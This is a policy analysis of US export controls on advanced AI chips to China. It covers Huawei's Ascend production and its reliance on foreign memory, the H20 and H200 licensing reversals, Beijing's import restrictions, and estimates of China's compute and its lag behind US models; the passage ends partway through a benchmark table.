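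Chinese developers still usually train their models on Nvidia chips. Of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data, more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the documentation of about 4,000 popular open models and found that Zhipu was the only notable laboratory to disclose training on Huawei's Ascend chips. However, they found no indication of the hardware used for more than 40 per cent of the models, and a Chinese company might have reasons not to disclose its use of either Nvidia or Ascend chips.

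Labeling a model as trained on Nvidia or Huawei chips can mislead, because developers may use both. Press reports cited by Ríos and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek did so for V4, while DePue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the model's starting values. Both can be right if DeepSeek did the pre-training on Nvidia's chips and some later work on Huawei's. DeepSeek also reportedly runs V4 for customers on Huawei's Ascend 950.

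Chinese companies often seem to divide the work this way. ByteDance and Tencent have said that they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and save Nvidia's for training. ByteDance advertises jobs for experts in CUDA and for people who know Ascend. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference and for the later training of large models, but rarely for pre-training them. Huawei's output therefore mainly eases the shortage that limits how many people Chinese companies can serve, though it also frees Nvidia chips for training.

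### How much Huawei makes

McGuire's best-known figures are that Huawei produced about 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025 and would produce 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. He based these on assumptions meant to overstate Huawei's output. In his middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips.

| Estimate | Year | Output assumed or estimated | Compute compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
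| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 0.8 million chips | 5 per cent of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million chips | 4 per cent of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million chips | 2 per cent of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, middle case | 2027 | 2 million chips | 1 per cent of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress, via Feith | 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the United States' 6.89 million |
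| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's |

Huawei's share falls in McGuire's high case even though Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025. Because the 950 is slower than the 910C, Huawei's compute only slightly more than triples. Nvidia more than doubles its chip output, and each chip is much faster.

Huawei has so far done better than McGuire's middle case. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both put Huawei's total at about 800,000. The gap may partly depend on whether chips with foreign parts are counted. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is also midway between McGuire's two cases. Officials and analysts who favour controls underestimated how many chips Huawei would finish, but not by enough to change their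 conclusion about its size relative to Nvidia.

Forecasts on the other side were less accurate. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion article, expected Huawei to make 5 million chips like the 910C in 2026. Patel and colleagues had published a similar number a month earlier, but it was their estimate of what SMIC could support if Huawei had unlimited high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese memory, they expected Huawei to make 250,000 to 300,000.

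The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives a lower figure than Epoch AI. IFP's range, as Feith reported it in June, comes to roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents if each B300 counts as about 2.5. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) says that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make itself in 2026. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so this implies some 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is within that range. Epoch AI's total is higher at least partly because it includes chips that Huawei finished with foreign memory.

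### A growing share of China's market

Other forecasts for China's chip industry seem very different. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. Huawei reportedly expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion (Tom's Hardware). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, or 34 per cent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to IDC figures cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-owned newspaper Global Times.

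These figures don't contradict the low estimates of Huawei's output, because Chinese suppliers' share of the market can rise simply because the market shrinks. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent, from about 1.2 million a year earlier. If Chinese suppliers had sold 800,000 chips in both periods, their share would have risen from 40 to 54 per cent, but China would have ended up with fewer chips in total.

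Chinese suppliers did sell more. Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of its own AI chips, and at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000. But chip counts overstate how much computing power slower chips provide. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with about a twenty-fifth of the total computing power. Market share is the right figure for Nvidia's lost sales and Huawei's income, but not for how much AI China can train and run, which depends on computing power.

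### How much of a Chinese chip is Chinese

Much of the output credited to Huawei depends on parts it obtained from abroad. The largest source was TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of earlier American restrictions. Huawei evaded these restrictions by ordering through other companies. TSMC officially made the chips for the Chinese firm Sophgo, but an inspection showed that they matched Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC says it complied with the rules, reported the matter and stopped shipments to Sophgo.

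Estimates of the number of dies run from more than 2 million to more than 2.9 million. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Together they needed about 2 million dies:

507,000 + (653,000 × 2) + 152,000 ≈ 1,965,000.

TSMC could therefore have supplied nearly all of them, even allowing for some breakage. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so it isn't clear how many of the finished chips were Chinese-made. The record of those two years doesn't prove that SMIC could have supplied the chips alone.

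Huawei also relied on foreign memory. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million HBM stacks by the end of 2024, including 11.4 million from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in the month between when BIS announced the HBM controls and when companies had to comply. The month's notice thus allowed China to import more than half of the memory that Huawei's output depended on for the next two years. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

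Some high-bandwidth memory (HBM) later reached China despite the ban. Patel and colleagues reported that two Asian distributors had supplied China with non-working chips with HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. Patel's team believed this trade stopped after they exposed it. They also suspected that TSMC was still making Huawei's network switches and data-centre processors through front companies.

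Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much of this dependence remains. The last column converts Epoch's chip counts to H100-equivalents, at 0.76 per 910C and 0.51 per 950.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 |
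| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory provide over two-fifths of the compute, and those with Chinese HBM about one-seventh. The estimate for smuggled memory is especially weak, because Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in two companies' revenue. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, so later years will be a better test of what China can make.

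Patel and colleagues had thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei decided to build half of its 2026 chips around it anyway, which is the main reason its output didn't collapse as they had predicted. The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduced the quality of Huawei's chips as well as their number.

### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

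Castro and Huang hold that the controls pushed China into making its own chips. China was already working towards this before the controls. In 2014 Beijing began its largest campaign to build a semiconductor industry, and public spending on it has since reached an estimated $150 billion. The government wanted domestic suppliers to meet 70 per cent of China's demand for chips by 2025, and its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness.

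The campaign missed its target by a wide margin, with a domestic share of about 30 per cent in 2025. According to CSIS, it struggled before 2022 because Chinese customers preferred foreign products, which were better. Despite years of subsidies, Chinese companies supplied only 10 to 15 per cent of the chip-making equipment sold in China. By 2025 their share was 35 per cent. CSIS concludes that the controls motivated buyers to switch in a way official pressure had not, because buyers could no longer count on foreign supplies. American toolmakers told CSIS researchers that Chinese factories were replacing American tools wherever they could.

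The Global Times article *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* also credits the controls with accelerating Chinese industry, but a Chinese state newspaper has a strong incentive to tell Americans that their policy is futile.

The timing fits CSIS's explanation, but other things changed too. In 2024 the Chinese government reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and it set up another large investment fund. The controls may have prompted these steps, or the government may have been planning them anyway. Washington had also cut Huawei off from TSMC before 2022, so a comparison that starts in 2022 could miss some of the effect of American pressure.

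The controls barely touch older kinds of chip, and China's capacity to make these grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025. It now has about half of the world's capacity. CSIS thinks that most of China's recent gains in chipmaking equipment were probably also in machines for older chips. Chinese industry grew quickly where it could still buy foreign technology, as it did in Feith's examples of solar panels and electric cars. This suggests that state support and a large home market would have produced much of the growth without the controls. The controls may still have added to it by making buyers fear that Washington would restrict more products.

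The ban on Nvidia's best chips helps Huawei by sending it customers, money and programmers, but the controls on memory and equipment limit how many chips it can make. Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs if memory were unlimited, but at most 300,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone. This gap is a rough and exaggerated measure of the controls' effect, because the larger number assumes that SMIC would devote all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend chips. Even so, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in trade talks in 2025, which it would hardly have done if they were helping its industry.

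The evidence supports a narrower claim than Castro's and Huang's. The controls probably led Chinese companies to adopt and improve domestic chips sooner than they otherwise would have. But the controls did not start China's campaign for self-sufficiency, and up to 2026 they held back its production of advanced AI chips more than they helped it. Selling more American chips would not necessarily reverse this shift to domestic chips, because Beijing has resisted imports of the H200.

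That balance could shift as China's memory makers grow. Epoch AI breaks the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts, the amount of usable memory and the compute that each company's chips pair with it:

- 2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times the compute
- 2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times the compute

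By 2028, memory will be much less of a handicap, and Huawei's slow processors will matter more. The gap that year will be only about 32-fold in memory speed, which is often what counts in inference.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but four to six times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute in spring 2026. Export controls may therefore keep China far behind in relative terms without keeping its compute below any fixed level.

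Huawei also plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which would let it fit more transistors into a given area without finer printing. It has started with phone chips and intends to do the same with Ascend in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors two years earlier, on a much finer process. The export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got 45 per cent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of that year.

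## Whether the United States keeps to its own policy

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Together, the chips have more AI computing power than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Few of them reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government kept them out.

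Denial works only if a country maintains it for years, despite changes of government and pressure from its own companies. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell its Blackwell chips to China, but it changed its policy on older chips and on chips bound for other countries several times in less than two years.

### The Diffusion Rule, the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, four months after the Biden administration issued it. The Commerce Department argued that worldwide licensing would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. As ABC News reported, Nvidia and AMD feared that the rule would push some countries towards Chinese suppliers, and the European Commission complained that it would demote dozens of countries to a second tier.

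But BIS stopped enforcing the rule without formally rescinding it. The agency took 18 months to do that and issue the promised replacement, which restricts remote access. In the meantime, according to Reuters, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may also have bought chips outright. BIS maintained that they had needed licences since 2023, but it didn't publish guidance saying so until 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports one unnamed supply-chain source's estimate that these subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips through this gap in guidance by then. If those were B200s, every 100,000 would match the arithmetic speed of about 228,000 H100s.

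The United States reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip after about three months. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, because a buyer might use it in a supercomputer. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) quotes Nvidia's disclosure that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". In July the Commerce Department said it would grant the licences, and in August President Trump called the H20 obsolete. Mondaq explains that BIS had imposed the restriction through a private letter, which lets it restrict one manufacturer's products without publishing a rule. Restrictions of this kind can be imposed and lifted quickly.

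The government also negotiated a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from these licensed sales. Former officials doubted that this was legal, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the arrangement would give the government an incentive to approve sales of technology that improves China's AI.

On 8 December 2025, Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government (Covington, 2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20. Trump argued that the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips (The Standard, *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*).

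BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, fits just inside both limits. An exporter has to show that:

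- it will send China and Macau no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States
- the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment
- the buyer will screen its own customers, to keep prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely

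The government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the tariff applies to chips imported into the United States for customers elsewhere. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. This detour allows inspection and probably also has a legal purpose, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

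All these concessions involved chips that were no longer Nvidia's best. The H200 went on sale in 2024, and Washington approved it for China after Blackwell had replaced it. If the government treated each later generation the same way, China would get every chip a year or two late. The controls would then only delay China's access, even if the rules for the newest chips never changed.

### How much computing power the licences covered

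BIS approved about 26 per cent of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia, AMD and other exporters asked to send to China in the six months that the House data cover. *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), a Russian account of the data, reports that BIS approved 21 of 54 applications, denied one, returned nine without a decision and was still reviewing the other 23. BIS therefore reduced the total mainly by leaving applications undecided, since it approved all but one of those it decided.

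Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got permission for all the chips they had asked for.

These four companies are on the Pentagon's list of businesses that it accuses of aiding China's military, and they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. McGuire called this "astonishing" and asked whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India. The department replied that its rule imposes significant security requirements. Of the four companies in McGuire's figure, only Tencent, with 17 per cent of the chips, was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February but then withdrawn the list, and it named them again in June.

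Converting the approvals into H100-equivalents requires knowing who made the chips. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100, because it has the same arithmetic speed and differs mainly in its memory. AMD's MI325X performs about 1.32 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) gives the manufacturer for just over half of the approved chips.

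| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 174,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 174,000 |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 24,780 | 75,000 | 124,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None | 75,000 |
| All others | 405,000 from both makers | | 405,000 to 535,000 |
| Total | 880,000 from both makers | | 950,000 to 1.08 million |

If all the approved chips had been delivered, they would have added about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had in spring 2026. If BIS had approved every request, the chips would have more than doubled China's compute. These estimates assume that every chip was an H200 or MI325X, which the released data don't confirm. The increase would have been larger for running trained models, because both chips have faster memory than the H100.

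Licensing data have misled people before. In 2021, the same House committee released figures showing that BIS had approved, in about six months, 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for suppliers of Huawei and SMIC, which were both under trade restrictions at the time. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes BIS's warning that licences do not show what the companies received. The approvals also show that BIS was making large exceptions to its restrictions under both Trump and Biden, well before the H200.

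### What arrived

As of 11 May 2026, five months after Trump's announcement, Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of the approved chips. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 a chip, the price that Chinese buyers were reportedly offered, this would be about 89,000 H200s, or a tenth of the number approved. The total also includes other Hopper products (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026), so the true number of H200s is probably lower.

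Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China in November. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced this on 17 November, the day after BIS released its remote-access rule, but gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter mainland China.

### Why Beijing kept the chips out

Chinese officials had begun to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips before the H200 was on offer. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold no H20s as a result and stopped making them.

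China also resisted the H200. Mediafax's *China a blocat cipurile Nvidia H200*, citing Reuters' sources, reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs refused to let the chip in, and officials summoned technology companies to warn them against buying it unless strictly necessary. Nvidia had expected orders for more than a million chips, and its suppliers stopped making parts.

Brookings offers four explanations for Beijing's behaviour:

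- The government wants a strong domestic chip industry and will accept weaker AI models for a while to get it. In the same way, it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while China UnionPay improved.
- It learned from the H20 that Washington could withdraw permission at any time.
- Chinese companies can work around the lack of American chips with better software and new chip designs.
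- It cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model.

The second explanation is convincing, because the H20 was legal, then banned, then legal again within four months. A planner who watched this has good reason not to build a national industry on the H200. The third is weaker, because Beijing began to make exceptions in July, after Brookings had concluded in June that American companies had lost the Chinese market for good.

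*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (Straits Times, 2026) reported that China would let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Each company had to tell the government how many chips it wanted and why. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. This fits Chinese companies' practice of keeping Nvidia chips mainly for training.

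China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved each purchase separately. It told companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. But the city doesn't have enough electricity and space for them, so most would have to stay in storage. A server with eight H200s uses about 10 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At that rate, 600,000 chips would need 750 megawatts, while Hong Kong's data centres have about 581 in total.

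Beijing was able to refuse the H200 partly because Chinese companies were renting better chips abroad. BIS's remote-access rule makes renting harder, so the H200 should now be more valuable to China. However, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 by the time the rule took effect.

### The pressures on Washington

Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion when BIS restricted the H20, and Huang lobbied for months before Trump approved the H200. Since then the government has had its own financial interest in the sales. The 25% tariff could have raised roughly $600 million from $2.4 billion in quarterly sales. That is a tiny part of the federal budget, but about three times BIS's entire budget for 2025.

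China can also retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. The day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some American and European carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

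The H20 reversal came in July, after the two governments had agreed to soften some of their recent export controls. According to Mondaq, the reversal was consistent with that agreement. In October, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year when Trump met President Xi Jinping. The United States in turn suspended a new rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it. Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks later.

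The timing suggests that Washington was trading controls for rare earths, but doesn't prove it for each decision. The US trade representative said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May 2026. BIS also released its remote-access rule three days before they met again in November, even though China's commerce ministry had warned against new restrictions. The ministry then promised countermeasures. China's leverage over rare earths has made the controls more damaging to the United States, but hasn't given China a veto over them.

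The controls on chip-making equipment depend on allies, whose companies also lose sales. Chatham House argues that Washington's reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to plan their industrial policies. The reversals also make it harder to ask allies to give up sales. A Dutch minister asked to stop sales of older lithography machines can reply that the United States is itself selling H200 chips to China.

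In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without this equipment. Bloomberg Law, in *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026), expected objections from the White House and industry.

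Congress has generally wanted stricter controls than the president. In January the same committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China and ban Blackwell sales there for two years, as Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported. A law would be much harder to reverse than a letter from BIS. But in late November several such bills were still pending, and any not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

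### Too few officials

A case-by-case policy requires enough staff to review each application. BIS expected its January rule to add about 100 applications a year, each with evidence about American supply and the buyer's security and remote customers. Yet the bureau lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff in about a year, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. Kessler insisted on examining almost every application himself, the bureau also had to carry out investigations for the administration's tariffs, and applications took months.

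Delay in licensing holds back lawful exports, so in the short run it can look like strict control. It does nothing to stop smugglers, who don't apply for licences, and it leaves officials less time to look for them.

BIS was also slow to act against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several agencies, including his own, had wanted to put the company on the Entity List. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning in May. BIS listed Megaspeed only in late November, after the scandal that led to Huang's resignation. Nvidia says it had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, 17 months before the listing.

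### The case for selling

Supporters of selling older chips to China say the sales could slow China's chip industry while the United States keeps the best chips for itself. Huang argues that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, deprive Huawei of customers and help pay for American research. Kessler defended the H200 decision with a similar argument in January, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

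Beijing's conduct is the best evidence for this argument. If H200 imports did no harm to Chinese chipmakers, the government would have little reason to leave 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong while its AI companies were short of compute. But the same conduct shows that Beijing controls how many chips enter, which is why the plan may not work. It can admit enough to help its best developers train models and stop before Huawei loses many customers. China would then get most of the benefit of American chips without coming to depend on them.

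Moolenaar disputed the claim, which had reportedly influenced Trump, that Huawei was catching up. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he argued that Huawei's recent gains came from parts it had obtained illegally from Taiwan and South Korea, and that its next chip would be worse. That chip, the Ascend 950PR, did turn out slower than its predecessor.

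Moolenaar had earlier proposed a different test for exports, reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He would allow sales of American chips that are at most slightly better than the best China can make in quantity. The H200 would fail, since its TPP is about twice that of the 950PR. His test would let American companies compete with Huawei without giving China much that it couldn't make itself, but BIS would have to keep revising the limit as Chinese chips improved.

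Democrats objected on military grounds. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a 2018 law calling for the United States to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. According to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, they also noted that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications". The department was prosecuting people for smuggling the H200 to China the same month Trump agreed to sell it there.

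The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research is weak while chips are scarce. China's licensed purchases made up about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the remote-access rule could cost Nvidia a further $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. It also reports Kress's reply that other customers were waiting for the chips and that the rule wouldn't reduce total revenue. If Kress is right, Nvidia can pay for its research without China. It would need Chinese customers more if demand elsewhere fell.

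Scarcity also means that sales to China can leave American buyers with fewer chips. In March 2026, IFP examined whether they would. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Comparing their TPP gives

(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,824) ≈ 1.7.

For each unit of computing power that China gained from a new H200, American customers would lose 1.7. This figure assumes the extreme case, in which memory makers can't increase their output at all, but all three large suppliers had sold out their production for 2026. Nvidia's response to a delay in Chinese imports supports the claim that sales to China reduce American supply. When Beijing held up imports in early March, Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips for American customers.

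IFP found only weak evidence that exporting the H200s Nvidia already had in stock would deprive Americans of chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in late 2025, and sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some Americans might still have bought the chips at the price offered to China, which was below the $30,000 to $34,000 charged online. But Nvidia had also made another 250,000 H200s for China by early March, and IFP concluded that making these had probably taken capacity away from chips for the United States.

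## How far behind China is, and how much of the lag is due to the controls

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which roughly matched the best American models from about five months earlier. That spring, China had roughly a sixth as much compute as the rest of the world. China therefore had a large shortage of chips but a fairly short lag in models. The controls may not have caused all of the shortage or all of the lag, because Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American companies, and trailed them, even without the controls.

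### China's share of the world's compute

| Source | ChinaTalk, spring 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Share of the world's 20 million | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2.3 per cent | About 1.2 million, including Chinese-made chips |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 2.3 per cent | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
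| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 4.5 per cent | Included with lawful imports |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million | 5.1 per cent | Not counted |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 14 per cent | About 1.9 million without rented chips |

Epoch AI says the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases are equal to about a quarter of lawful and Chinese-made chips combined, but it doesn't list those two categories separately. Its total for chips inside China is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

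ChinaTalk made a second estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader commenting on the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit operations.

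American companies can use most of the compute that China can't, so the ratio is about 17.2 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million, or six to one. Across ChinaTalk's range, it could be as low as three to one or as high as ten to one. China's stock has grown since the spring. ChinaTalk later estimated that 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents made up about a fifth of China's compute in November, which implies a total near 6 million, but the world's stock also grew over those months.

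### How long China takes to match American records

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise as models improve, choosing the values that best fit the models' actual scores. This lets it compare models that took different tests. On the resulting scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

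American companies have held the record on this index since 2023. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026 to show how long it took a Chinese model to equal or beat some of the American records.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months |
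|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 8 |
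| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 5 |

The lag shrank sharply when DeepSeek copied the new idea of reasoning models, grew in 2025 and shrank again in 2026. If compute were all that mattered and China were falling further behind in it every year, the lag should have grown steadily.

Small changes in model scores can shift the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months matches the time from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2, in May 2024. In the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2 falls 1.6 points short of GPT-4, so the lag becomes 18 months. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored one point below o3. One more point would have reduced the lag behind o3 from nine months to seven.

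### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reported a lag of about eight months in May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treats a model as a student and each task as an exam question, with

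probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results, giving each field equal weight. It reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. That gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds of success, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

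DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as good as American models only two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 per cent | 96 per cent | 1.0 |
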